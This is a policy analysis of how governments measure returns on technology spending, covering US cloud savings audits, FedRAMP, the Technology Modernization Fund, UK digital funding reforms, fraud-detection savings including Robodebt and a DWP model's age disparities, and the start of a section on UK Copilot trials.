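By 2014 the seven agencies could show savings of about $96 million, from 22 of their 101 cloud services. Officials gave two main reasons why the others had saved nothing. Agencies had moved some services to improve them rather than to spend less, and in other cases the cost of a new or better service cancelled out any saving. These purchases may still have been worthwhile, but their benefits did not free up money in the budget.

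The 2019 audit covered more agencies and found a similar gap in savings data. Thirteen of the 16 agencies reported savings, which totaled $291 million since 2014, including about $100 million from GSA. The savings came from 77 of 488 cloud investments, and the agencies had no savings data for the other 411. The Defense Department, the State Department and the Social Security Administration could not give a savings figure for any of their investments, and Defense listed 115. The VA reported $100,000 in savings from 42 investments.

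The $291 million saved is about 11% of the $2.6 billion that the agencies reported spending on cloud investments from 2015 to 2017. That ratio is a poor measure of whether the cloud paid off, since nobody knows how much the other 411 investments saved.

Officials gave the auditors several reasons for the missing data. The investment systems at Defense, Treasury and the VA could not record cloud savings. Treasury sometimes ran an old system alongside its replacement and paid for both for a while. The Department of Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration had built some applications directly in the cloud, so there was no earlier system to compare them with. To calculate savings for these applications, somebody would have had to estimate, before the project started, the cost of a server that the agency never bought.

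OMB's form for reporting savings made matters worse because it had no category for the cloud. OMB had asked for quarterly savings reports since 2013, and agencies had to attribute each saving to an initiative, such as data centres or software licences. The health department's officials said they did not expect to track savings beyond what FITARA required, which they took to mean data centre consolidation and one other initiative.

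Data centres show how a proper category can help agencies report savings. In a separate audit, GAO found that 19 agencies had reported an estimated $1.1 billion in savings and avoided costs from consolidating data centres between 2011 and 2013. An agency that closes a building can point to the rent and electricity it no longer pays for. That total may include some cloud savings, since one way to empty a data centre is to move its systems to the cloud.

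GAO recommended in 2019 that OMB require agencies to report cloud savings every quarter. OMB staff had already said they wanted to limit the reporting burden, and in March 2024 an OMB official said the office did not intend to act on the recommendation, according to GAO. Fourteen of the 16 agencies have since set up ways to track these savings themselves, so there may now be savings data that no one has added up.

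At least six agencies spent their savings on other technology. The Education Department, for example, put $498,000 into its network. These savings were cashable because agencies could redirect the money, but they kept it in their technology budgets. Agencies do have to repay money they receive from a separate modernisation fund, which Congress created in December 2017.

In more recent pilots, which GSA ran between 2023 and 2024, seven agencies monitored their cloud bills closely, switched off idle machines and committed to longer terms in return for discounts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported savings of about 40% a year. But the pilots compared careful use of the cloud with careless use, so their results do not show whether the cloud is cheaper than an agency's own servers. The pilots do show how hard it would have been to write an accurate business case in advance. In the 2026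 report, 17 of 24 agencies found cloud costs difficult to manage, and Commerce Department officials said that an old system's needs did not translate directly into cloud usage, which left costs uncertain for the first few years.

### FedRAMP

A federal agency is not supposed to use a computer system until one of its officials has reviewed the system's security and signed an authorisation. Many agencies may want the same cloud service, and each would have to repeat the review. Kundra's 2010 plan proposed to "approve once and use often". OMB set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) for this purpose in December 2011. GSA opened it in June 2012, 18 months after Cloud First began and in the same month that agencies were due to finish moving their first three services.

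Under the original process, a supplier documented its security controls and an independent assessor tested them. Then an agency, or a board of the chief information officers of Defense, Homeland Security and GSA, decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Other agencies could reuse the result, and the supplier had to keep reporting on its security. Getting approved commonly took suppliers a year or more.

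Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost of authorisation. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) collected estimates from agencies and suppliers that ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because organisations counted different things. OMB responded in July 2024 by telling agencies to report what they spend on authorisations.

Suppliers must also decide whether authorisation is worth its cost. If authorisation costs $1 million and a supplier earns $200,000 a year from each agency that uses its service, it needs five years to recover the money with one agency as a customer, or one year with five. A small company that expects only one federal customer may sensibly decide not to seek authorisation. The agency then finds no approved product, and its officials experience this as a security delay, although it results partly from the supplier's decision about profit.

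The number of FedRAMP authorisations rose by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023. All 24 major agencies took part in the programme in 2019, but many also used cloud services it had not authorised, and some again reported doing so in the 2024 audit. FedRAMP therefore stopped fewer purchases than its rules imply. VA programmers had earlier got around a ban on their computers in a similar way.

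Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022. Under OMB's guidance of July 2024, FedRAMP's director can approve a service directly, and an agency can try out an unapproved one for up to 12 months under a temporary authorisation. In March 2025 GSA announced a larger redesign, FedRAMP 20x, in which automated checks replace much of the written documentation and suppliers no longer need an agency sponsor. GSA tested the new process on low-risk services in 2025, gave AI assistants priority, and from late 2025 extended the tests to services that hold more sensitive data.

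### Return test or security approval?

In GAO's 2026 report, 15 of 24 agencies said they had difficulty obtaining authorised cloud services. GAO used March 2025 as the reference point for much of its work on these challenges, so the finding mostly describes the programme before the redesign. It also doesn't measure how long the delays were. The same number of agencies blamed outdated purchasing regulations, which are written for products and services with predictable prices and fit poorly with cloud bills that change every month.

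The clearest evidence concerns the old systems that made up most of the unexamined 67% in 2014. Agencies were waiting until these systems needed replacing and had not yet compared costs or asked whether an approved supplier existed, so neither formal test can have held the systems up. According to FedTech (2014), existing systems also tied up much of the budget and left little money for the cloud. About three-quarters of federal technology spending goes on running what agencies already have. An agency may therefore lack the money to start a move even if it knows the move would pay for itself in three years.

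In the early years, a lack of approved suppliers probably mattered more for new projects. Agencies named it as a barrier in 2014, two years after FedRAMP opened. A return test cannot explain why an agency that wanted a cheap service found no approved supplier, unless suppliers had calculated that the return did not justify seeking approval.

In their plans for fiscal 2019, agencies listed about 4,500 systems that they had assessed for the cloud but not moved. The evidence doesn't show whether cost or the lack of an authorised supplier kept them off it. Agencies had to tell OMB whether an investment used the cloud or whether they had yet to consider it, but the answers GAO describes did not include a reason for deciding against it. The health department began asking its staff to justify such decisions in 2015, and a similar question across the government would have shown how often each obstacle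 applied.

Cloud First reversed the burden of proof, making the cloud easier to justify, but the cloud's share of spending rose by only about two percentage points in five years. This is some indirect evidence that the return test was not the main obstacle to adoption, although the policy never removed the test entirely, and no comparable group of agencies went without the policy. FedRAMP 20x could provide similar evidence about security approval. If approval was holding agencies back, they should start buying newly authorised services soon after it is granted. Analysts would need better data to see this in the spending figures, because the contract database allows only one code per contract.

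## The Technology Modernization Fund and the UK's digital funding reforms

Under Cloud First, agencies still had to pay for new services from their own budgets. The Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in December 2017, let agencies with ageing systems borrow from a central pot instead of waiting for their next budget. Officials have changed the repayment terms three times since then, so the dates of the fund's projects provide a rough test of whether agencies adopt technology sooner when the terms are looser. The UK government began testing its own alternatives in 2025.

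### How an agency borrows

An agency applying to the Technology Modernization Fund starts with a short proposal and, if the fund's board is interested, writes a full one with detailed finances. The board has seven voting members and is chaired by the federal chief information officer. By law, the board must look for projects with a high probability of success, which depends partly on a strong business case. The fund kept the business case but moved the decision out of the annual budget. Under OMB's 2018 guidelines, each proposal also needed a reliable estimate of savings, approved by the agency's finance office.

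GSA, which runs the fund, signs a repayment agreement with the agency before transferring any money. According to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), agencies originally had to repay the full amount plus a fee, starting within a year of the first transfer and finishing within five years. They could repay it from the project's savings, but they owed the money even if the project saved nothing.

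If an agency borrows $10 million to replace a system and cuts its running costs by $2.5 million a year, it can repay $2 million a year for five years and still save $500,000 a year. If it borrows the same amount to protect its records from hackers, the benefit may be larger, but none of it appears in the budget, so the agency has to cut $2 million a year from something else to repay the loan. A service shared by several agencies has a similar problem, because much of the saving goes to agencies that did not borrow.

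In its guidance on the money it received in 2021, the Technology Modernization Fund acknowledged that requiring full repayment had discouraged agencies from submitting a wider range of proposals. By August 2021, the board had approved only 11 projects, worth about $89 million of the $175 million that Congress had first provided, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2021).

### A billion dollars and easier terms

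In March 2021 Congress added $1 billion to the fund in its pandemic relief law, and GSA stopped charging new projects the fee. Two months later the administration announced new repayment terms, described in Nextgov's *OMB Prioritizes Cyber, COVID Tech For New TMF Payback Model* (2021). Projects that saved their own agency money would still repay in full. Others could ask to repay 75%, 50% or 25%, and the most urgent could repay very little. GAO ruled in July 2022 that the law allowed this.

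GSA tightened the terms in February 2024, requiring agencies to repay at least half of the money, and in May 2025 it made full repayment the normal rule again. The table groups GAO's list of 68 unclassified projects by start date.

| Project start | Terms for new projects | Projects | Projects per year | Invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 to March 2021 | Full repayment plus a fee | 11 | 4 | $75 million |
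| April 2021 to February 2024 | Full, partial or minimal repayment | 39 | 13 | $709 million |
| March to December 2024 | At least half, with exceptions | 18 | 22 | $236 million |

The first total is below $89 million because some agencies later narrowed their projects.

Projects started more than three times as often after 2021, when the terms became easier and the fund grew almost sevenfold. A lack of money is a weak explanation for the slow start, since the board had not committed half of its first $175 million. But the larger fund may have encouraged more agencies to apply. The board's priorities also changed after the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers reached federal networks through a supplier's software. Six projects worth $301 million began in September 2021, and $187 million of that went to Login.gov, a sign-in service that many agencies share. A count of projects is not enough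 to separate these causes, or to tell whether agencies applied more often or the board accepted more of their proposals.

The February 2024 tightening of repayment terms is a cleaner test because the fund was not growing at the time. Congress took back $100 million that fiscal year. The number of projects started each year rose from 13 to 22 after the change, but it should have fallen if repayment terms determined how many projects started. However, some of the agencies may have agreed their terms before the change, and the new rule is still fairly generous because it can forgive half the debt.

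The later slowdown does not fit the theory well either. GAO lists no project that started between January and early June 2025, so the pause began months before GSA restored full repayment. A new administration had taken office in January. The board funded only three more projects that year, although the fund still held nearly $200 million in December.

The terms seem to have had more effect on what agencies proposed. Two of the first 11 projects expected no savings, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a contractors' organisation that summarised the 2021 audit. By June 2025, 37 of 68 projects expected none. If those 37 include the two early projects, 35 of the 57 later ones, or 61%, expected no savings. Some of this shift reflects the security priorities of 2021, but such projects would have been hard to finance under full repayment.

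An award shows only that money was available. Of the 57 later projects, 50 were still under way in June 2025 and two were complete. The fund also invested only about $1.03 billion over seven years, less than 1% of one year's federal technology budget, so even a large effect on its own projects would barely change the overall pace of federal adoption.

### Savings promised and savings delivered

As of June 2025, agencies expected 24 of the projects to save $1.06 billion. Eleven of these had saved a combined $13.5 million, or 1.3% of the expected total. GAO did not find this surprising, because projects with 98% of the expected savings will not finish delivering them until fiscal 2027 or later. Still, the fund's office had cost $21.2 million to run by the end of 2024.

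The total has also fallen. GAO counted $14.8 million in savings from eight projects in February 2023, more than the total for the eleven projects reported over two years later. Agencies must have revised some of their earlier figures, or the auditors counted them differently.

Most of the promised savings depend on very few projects. The Department of Agriculture expects to save $579 million by modernising its network and had saved $4 million by June 2025. The VA expected to save $210 million with a new identity system but cut its estimate to $35 million in June 2026, because it is still paying for licences that the earlier estimate left out. That revision lowers total expected savings to about $885 million, nearly two-thirds of it from the Agriculture project.

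Completed projects give a better idea of how reliable the estimates are. GAO checked the six that had expected savings and had had at least a full fiscal year to produce them. Two had met their targets or were on track, and four had not. Five of the six began before the 2021 law, under the strict terms:

| Project | Borrowed | Expected savings | Actual savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing: moving a mainframe to the cloud | $13.9 million | $48.2 million | None |
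| Agriculture: crop inspection system | $8.0 million | $5.2 million | $3.6 million |
| GSA: application modernisation | $7.3 million | $1.3 million | $0.6 million |
| Labor: processing of labour certificates | $3.5 million | $6.5 million | $1.6 million, with more expected |
| Agriculture: infrastructure and cloud | $0.2 million | $0.9 million | $0.6 million |

Together these agencies borrowed about $32.8 million and expected to save $62 million. Even if the Labor Department reaches its full target, they will have saved about $11.2 million, roughly a third of what they borrowed. Most of the gap comes from the housing department, where the cost of moving to the cloud cancelled out the savings from leaving the old machine. GSA and the crop inspection project dropped planned features and lost the savings expected from them.

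The original rule did not reliably select projects that could repay their loans out of savings. GSA and the crop inspection project did not expect savings to cover their repayments. An agency whose savings fall short has to repay from the rest of its budget, which protects the fund but does little to improve the forecasts. GAO found in 2021 that 10 of the first 11 projects had not fully followed good practice in estimating costs.

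GSA objects that GAO's totals leave out cost avoidance, meaning future spending that an agency no longer expects to need. Replacing a system before it fails can avoid a large repair bill without lowering this year's budget. GAO agreed that including cost avoidance would raise the total, but Congress had asked it to report savings. Avoided costs are also harder to check, because they depend on an estimate of what the agency would otherwise have spent.

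### AI projects under full repayment

The fund's authority to make new investments expired in December 2025. Congress restored it early in 2026, but only until 30 September, and *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reported a further extension to 11 December. Unless Congress acts again, new awards will stop then, although agencies will keep repaying existing loans. The fund had about $200 million left in June, according to FedScoop's *TMF wants to fund AI, faster permitting tech projects*, and a fiscal 2027 spending bill would add only $5 million.

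In July the Technology Modernization Fund (2026) asked agencies for AI projects that would prepare data, run pilots or put tools into wide use. Agencies that wanted a decision by the end of September had to send an initial proposal by 24 July. On 30 September the fund published four awards worth $83.4 million, according to *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026). If all of that comes out of the June balance, about $117 million remains, plus whatever agencies have repaid since. The awards came about ten weeks after the proposal deadline, far faster than the 18 months an ordinary budget takes, even though the board expected full repayment. The approaching end of the fund's authority probably helped.

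The State Department's award shows how full repayment works when the main benefit is staff time. The department will receive $17.3 million for AI agents that handle help-desk requests and assist with research. The fund expects them to save more than 100,000 hours a year, worth about $15 million in the first year and $20 million in the second. That is as much as $200 an hour, unless the dollar figures also include other people's time. At $50 an hour, the rate used earlier for the hypothetical benefits agency, 100,000 hours would be worth $5 million. Repaying the loan over five years would take about $3.5 million a year, so the department would have to turn roughly 70% of those hours into budget savings or find the money elsewhere.

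The Department of Agriculture is borrowing $10 million to merge ten environmental review systems into one. The fund expects this to save 1.8 million hours a year, about the work of 1,000 full-time staff. The department would need to turn only about 2% of that time into budget savings to cover its payments. If these estimates are even roughly right, full repayment is a serious obstacle for the first project but easy for this one.

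### What the UK government found wrong

British officials worried more about what happens when a project's money runs out than about borrowing. The UK government's *State of digital government review* (January 2025) found that public bodies spend over £26 billion a year on digital technology and employ nearly 100,000 digital and data specialists. According to Computer Weekly, the review also found that government favours new programmes and neglects maintaining existing systems, even though old systems can cost three to four times as much to maintain as modern ones. About a quarter of central government's systems are outdated, and the share reaches 70% in the worst organisations (UK government, 2025).

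The way departments fund projects helps explain this. A department receives money to build a service, and the team moves on when the project ends. The money to run and improve the service then comes from a yearly budget that managers can cut at short notice. Small repairs go undone until the system is bad enough to justify replacing it, which needs another large business case.

Accounting rules are another difficulty. The government sets separate budgets for capital investment and day-to-day spending, and software subscriptions usually count as day-to-day spending. Some departments that had planned to pay for technology out of capital found it hard to move the money when suppliers switched to subscriptions.

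The UK government's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (March 2025) examined the approval process. Senior officials generally thought that business cases suited large programmes but were too complicated for small ones. For new technologies such as generative AI, the detail required at the start could be "completely prohibitive", because nobody could yet predict the benefits well enough. The reviewers drew on 18 survey responses, 21 interviews and workshops with 35 people. This is enough to identify a complaint, but opinions about delay give little idea of how long the delays are.

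The reviewers also heard that much of the burden came from departments' internal checks rather than the Treasury. Many departments did not use flexible funding methods that the Treasury already allowed. Some judged security work by its ratio of benefits to costs when they should have looked for the cheapest way to reduce the risk. The Treasury's Green Book review later in 2025 found the same reliance on the ratio, and the 2026 edition of the Green Book tries to reduce it. The Treasury also planned new guidance on old technology, including how to estimate the cost of keeping it.

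### Paying in stages

The government proposed four funding models, and the most relevant to AI is staged funding. A team makes a shorter, more tentative case, receives a small amount, and gets more only if it shows progress. Otherwise the money goes to something else.

Suppose a department is considering a £5 million AI system that has a 30% chance of working and would produce £12 million in benefits if it did. Without discounting, committing the full £5 million at the start has an expected value of 0.3 × £12 million − £5 million, a loss of £1.4 million. Suppose instead that a £0.5 million trial would reveal whether the system works, and the department would spend the other £4.5 million only if it did. The expected value becomes 0.3 × (£12 million − £4.5 million) − £0.5 million, a gain of £1.75 million.

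The same technology fails one test and passes the other, though the department has not lowered its standard for value. This result depends on the trial being cheap and informative, and on officials being willing to stop. A department that continues whatever the trial shows would again face a loss of £1.4 million.

A second model gives continuous funding to teams that run live services, combining the budgets for operating and improving a service. Its nearest British precedent is GOV.UK Notify, which public bodies use to send messages. Continuous funding let the Notify team adapt the service quickly during the pandemic, and the government says this cost less than its earlier plan to hire a supplier for an emergency alert system. The third model covers a group of related projects with one business case lasting several years, and departments can move money between the projects. Under the fourth,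 departments can bid for money to make old systems safer even if the work will not produce cashable savings.

The government planned to start one project under each of the first three models between April and June 2025, including work with the NHS and the Ministry of Defence. Think Digital Partners' *government to overhaul spending on tech in public sector* (2025) named GOV.UK Chat, an experimental chatbot for government information, as the first test of staged funding. Officials promised yearly progress reports and aimed to make the models permanent by the 2027 spending review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. Projects that began in spring 2025 have had at most 20 months to produce results, which is too short to show whether continuous funding keeps services in better condition. With one project per model, evaluators will also need to compare them with similar projects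 on ordinary funding to tell whether the new route is faster.

The reviewers cited the American fund as a model, describing it as a self-sustaining cycle in which savings from finished projects pay for new ones. But the five early projects above will repay only about a third of their loans from savings. A quicker Treasury process will also save little time if departments' own checks cause much of the delay, as the reviewers were told.

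## Fraud and overpayment detection: projects whose savings can be counted

Many of the projects discussed so far did poorly on return tests because their benefits were hard to turn into cash. Software that detects fraud and overpayments helps a government recover money or avoid paying it out, and a budget office can enter the amount in its accounts. A return test may therefore steer agencies towards detection, even where another use of the same technology would do more good.

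Suppose a benefits agency can spend $1 million on one of two AI tools. The first finds $3 million of overpayments. The second helps people fill in the application form, and they claim $3 million they are already legally entitled to. In the agency's accounts, the first tool gains $2 million and the second loses $4 million, because every successful claim adds to spending.

The cost-benefit method in OMB's Circular A-94 would not produce this gap. It leaves transfers out of net present value because one side's gain is the other's loss. Each tool costs $1 million and moves $3 million, so the choice depends on effects that are harder to value in dollars, such as deterring fraud or relieving poor households. An analyst could reasonably refuse to count a fraudster's loss, which would favour the first tool, but much of the money that detection software finds comes from honest mistakes, some of them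 the government's own.

### Payment checks at the US Treasury

The U.S. Treasury sends more than 1.4 billion federal payments a year. At the start of fiscal 2023, it began using AI to spot suspicious cheques in near real time so it could reclaim the money from banks sooner. It recovered over $375 million that year, according to its announcement, *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M*.

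For fiscal 2024 the Treasury announced a much larger total of over $4 billion, up from $652.7 million. Nextgov/FCW's *AI tools helped Treasury recover billions in fraud and improper payments* (2024) gives the parts:

| Activity | Amount | Type of saving |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying high-risk transactions | $2.5 billion | Prevented |
| Machine learning on cheque fraud | $1 billion | Recovered |
| Risk-based screening | $500 million | Prevented |
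| Changes to the payment schedule | $180 million | Prevented |

The Treasury credited only the $1 billion specifically to machine learning. A recovered cheque leaves a bank record, but a prevented loss depends on an estimate of what would otherwise have happened. The Treasury declined to give examples because of "the nature of the schemes". The total also combines fraud with improper payments, which include any payment an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount.

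Later totals are hard to compare with this one. Service to America Medals, an awards programme for federal employees, credits the same team with $7 billion in 2024. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *About Do Not Pay* gives $11.7 billion for fiscal 2025, but that includes payments the Treasury helped to identify as well as those it prevented or recovered. Even that total is only about 6% of the $186 billion in improper payments that agencies estimated for the year, according to GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026).

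A simpler project has a clearer return. Do Not Pay is a Treasury service that lets agencies check a payee against several databases before they pay. In late 2023 it gained temporary access to the Social Security Administration's full list of deaths in a pilot that used ordinary data matching and did not need AI. According to GAO, the pilot stopped or recovered $113.5 million in its first year and cost $4.6 million, a net return of about 23 times the cost. Congress made the access permanent early in 2026, a little over two years after the pilot began, and GAO (2026) attributed the decision to the pilot's success. Some of the money might have come back anyway, because the Treasury can reclaim payments that banks credit to dead people's accounts.

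Do Not Pay spread even faster. In fiscal 2026 the share of federal programmes with access rose from 4% to 99%, according to *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026). An executive order of March 2025 had directed agencies to use such checks, and the service is free to them, so programme managers had no purchase to justify. The number of records screened also almost quadrupled, to 2.3 billion. A separate check of 1.1 billion payments totalling $3.7 trillion caught $175 million about to be paid to dead people, or about five cents for every $1,000 checked.

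### How British benefit reviews got their money

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid out £290.8 billion in benefits and pensions in 2024–25 and overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the government has given the department £6.7 billion of earmarked money for fraud and error work over nine years, because the work would reduce benefit spending and the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, included the savings in its forecasts. Money for improving processes to prevent errors usually comes from the department's ordinary running budget. The auditors still concluded that preventing overpayments is the best value for money.

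This is fairly direct evidence that the rules steer spending. Work whose savings appear in the forecast gets its own funding, while other work, which may be more valuable, has to compete with everything else for money. The department's newer strategy, approved in November 2024, puts more weight on prevention.

The savings are less solid than a budget line suggests. The department adds up the overpayments it has found, reduced to allow for debts it will not collect, and the future overpayments it thinks it has stopped:

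saving = (past overpayment × share recovered) + (monthly overpayment × months it would have continued)

Suppose a reviewer finds that a claimant has been overpaid £200 a month for ten months. If the department expects to recover half of the £2,000, and assumes that the error would have lasted another year, it records a saving of £1,000 + £2,400 = £3,400. Over two-thirds of that comes from the assumed extra year. In 2023–24 the department changed its assumptions, which raised the savings recorded for overpayments detected from 2024–25 onwards. Reported savings rose from £1.35 billion to £2.0 billion between those years, and part of the rise may be due to the change.

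Most of the new money paid for staff. The largest programme, Targeted Case Review, checks existing claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. It grew from seven staff in February 2022 to 3,100 by April 2024, and a contractor then added about 2,600 more. By March 2025 it had cost about £358 million and saved an estimated £581 million, or £1.60 for each pound spent. In 2023 a senior official had told departments to expect £3 for each pound of counter-fraud spending. The DWP did not have to meet that standard because it had promised a public target for reducing fraud and error. It does not use the rate of return to judge its performance.

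The ratio should improve, since a review can keep producing savings for years. But the department expects £13.6 billion in savings by March 2030 and had achieved 4% of that. Officials also released money for the Technology Modernization Fund's projects on the basis of savings that were mostly still to come.

### One machine-learning model

Machine learning has played a small part in these savings. Since May 2022 the department has used a model to score requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. The model sends risky requests to a caseworker, who decides whether to pay without knowing that the model chose the case. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's statement that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The advances model is compatible with that statement because it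 refers payment requests to caseworkers.

The auditors reported savings of £4.4 million over three years. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, found that these came from about 7,000 rejected requests, or about £630 each. The savings averaged about £1.5 million a year, enough to pay 25 people £60,000 each. The department credits other controls with most of the fall in advances fraud, and it cannot say what the model cost because it never separated the model's costs from its other spending on data. The model has therefore run for more than four years without a published return on investment, even though it is in the part of government where returns are easiest to count.

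The promise of savings has not made machine learning spread quickly either. Three more models, aimed at the main sources of Universal Credit losses, had been in development since 2022–23 and were still not in use in October 2025. The department told the auditors that Denmark spent three to four years making data accurate and compatible across its public services, and now has about 100 models for tackling fraud. British benefit staff still use systems that cannot show everything the department knows about a claimant. Poor data probably delayed the three British models more than any return-on-investment test did.

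The model also burdens claimants in ways the savings formula omits. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups of claimants by how often the model referred them in 2024–25 and how often caseworkers then rejected their requests. Each figure below is relative to claimants aged 35 to 44, or to UK nationals in the last row.

| Group | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral was right |
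|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The evidence of a fault is strongest for older claimants. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often, and was right about them much less often. Its referrals of non-UK nationals were about as accurate as those of UK nationals, as one would expect if it applied the same standard to both groups. Still, a request from a non-UK national was more than twice as likely to be referred by mistake. The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, accepts the department's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). Other information in a claim could still produce the difference.

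Legitimate claimants whom the model refers wait a median of one extra day and have to find more evidence. The department considered this reasonable, partly because the model is 2.9 times better than random selection at finding fraud, and said it would retrain the model. It could test only one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, age, because too few referred claimants had answered its optional questions. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal analysis that also found disparities by disability and marital status.

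### What US agencies use AI for

If return tests steer agencies towards detection, their lists of AI uses should include many detection tools. In *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, written for the Beeck Center at Georgetown University, Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026) argue that a significant share of government AI looks for fraud, noncompliance and risk, which leaves less attention for delays and paperwork. The federal health insurance agency, for example, uses about 250 models and 500 staff to help review four to five million claims a day. The tax agency has 126 active AI uses, some of which choose returns to audit.

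The federal inventory of more than 3,600 AI uses supports this less firmly. Sidhu and Merluzzi give no percentage for fraud, compliance and risk. Their closest figure is that roughly half of recent uses are "mission-enabling", a category that covers finance, personnel and buildings. That category would include a tool that sorts job applications but might exclude a model that screens medical claims. A proper estimate would require reading and classifying the entries.

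Sidhu and Merluzzi report that eligible Americans miss out on more than $140 billion of federal benefits a year, partly because the paperwork is too hard. If an AI assistant helped people claim 1% of that, federal spending would rise by $1.4 billion a year, and an agency that had to show savings could not present the assistant as a success.

Benefits to the public can sometimes be counted. Wisconsin used AI to speed up occupational licensing for nurses, builders and others who need a licence to work. It issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, and workers gained an estimated $54 million in wages by starting sooner, though AI may not explain the whole increase. None of that money went directly to the licensing department's budget.

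### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the risk of counting little besides the money coming in. The scheme used fixed rules and simple arithmetic to compare two income figures, with no machine learning. In its May 2015 budget, the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures that included the scheme. Later extensions raised the projected savings above A$4 billion.

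Australian welfare payments depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients report as they go. The tax office held employers' figures for longer periods, often a whole year. When the employer's figure was higher than the total a person had reported, the system prompted the person to explain the difference. If they did not reply, or could not find old payslips, it spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and recalculated every payment.

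Suppose someone had no work for the first 13 fortnights of a year and received a benefit of A$500 in each. They then found a job, stopped claiming and earned A$26,000 by the end of the year. They owe nothing, but averaging gives them an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates that they were due only A$50 a fortnight and bills them for A$5,850.

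Staff had previously investigated these mismatches, and could ask employers for payslips. The scheme saved staff time largely by leaving that work to the recipients, some of whom had to account for jobs they had held years before.

Lawyers in the social services department had warned in late 2014 that debts based on averaged income would not comply with the law. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that such a debt was invalid. A judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid another A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

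The royal commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme had cost about A$971 million and saved about A$406 million, a net loss of about A$565 million even before the 2025 agreement. It also found that the proposal to cabinet did not disclose the legal problem.

The original savings estimate treated all the money the system would demand as money that people owed. It left out the risk that a court would reject the method and the staff needed to prove each debt properly. It also left out the hours recipients spent looking for payslips and their distress. Families told the commission about relatives who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Some of these costs are hard to price, but the legal risk and the cost of checking payslips were ordinary budget items, and an honest estimate of those two alone might have stopped the scheme.

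Britain's tax department made a milder mistake in 2025, when it stopped Child Benefit for thousands of families because incomplete travel records suggested they had left the country. According to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026), auditors thought the department was right to look for new methods but blamed staffing problems for some of the errors.

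### When official estimates ignore the gains

Savings that can be counted do not always help a project get funding. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates how each bill would change the deficit, and members of Congress often need those estimates to show how they will pay for new spending. CBO shares scoring guidelines with the Office of Management and Budget and the congressional budget committees. Under one of them, a bill that funds administration or programme management gets no credit for the revenue it brings in or the benefit payments it prevents. If Congress gives an agency $100 million for auditors who are expected to recover $500 million, the official estimate shows a cost of $100 million.

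The guideline is sensible because it stops legislators from offsetting a definite expense today with a hopeful forecast of what auditors will find over the next ten years. The results at the DWP and under Robodebt suggest that such forecasts deserve suspicion.

In August 2022, Congress was considering a bill to give the tax agency about $80 billion over ten years. CBO expected the money to raise about $204 billion in extra revenue but, under the guideline, left that out of the bill's official total. Congress provided the money anyway, so the guideline makes enforcement harder to fund but does not prevent it. Congress has also raised its own spending limits to fund reviews of disability benefits and work on health care fraud.

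The official estimates did not count the tax agency's expected gains when it asked for money, but they did count the revenue lost by cutting its funding, which helped it defend money it already had. When the House proposed in 2023 to take back $14.3 billion from the agency, CBO estimated that the cut would reduce revenue by about $26.8 billion and increase the deficit by $12.5 billion. Britain's forecaster counted the DWP's expected savings from the start, and the department received billions of pounds on the basis of those savings.

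## Microsoft Copilot trials in the UK civil service: one tool, three measurements

An AI office assistant saves thousands of people a few minutes at a time, but those minutes don't appear in government accounts as the money from fraud detection does. Between September 2024 and March 2025, British officials tried to measure the time saved by Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts emails and documents, summarises meetings and searches the files a user has permission to open. It works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs.

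The largest trial gave Copilot licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs digital work for all of central government, reported the results in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Two of the 12 organisations also evaluated their own use of the tool, the Department for Work and Pensions in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) and the Department for Business and Trade in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

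| | Government Digital Service | Department for Work and Pensions | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 3,549 | 1,000 |
| Trial | 30 September to 31 December 2024 | October 2024 to March 2025 | October to December 2024 |
| Who got them | Staff in 12 organisations | Volunteers and people their colleagues nominated | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random |
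| Main evidence | 7,115 survey replies | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 300 week-long diaries and 11 observed work sessions |
| Result | 26 minutes saved a day | 19 minutes saved a day | Between 1.3 hours saved and 0.6 hours lost per task |

### Asking users how much time they saved

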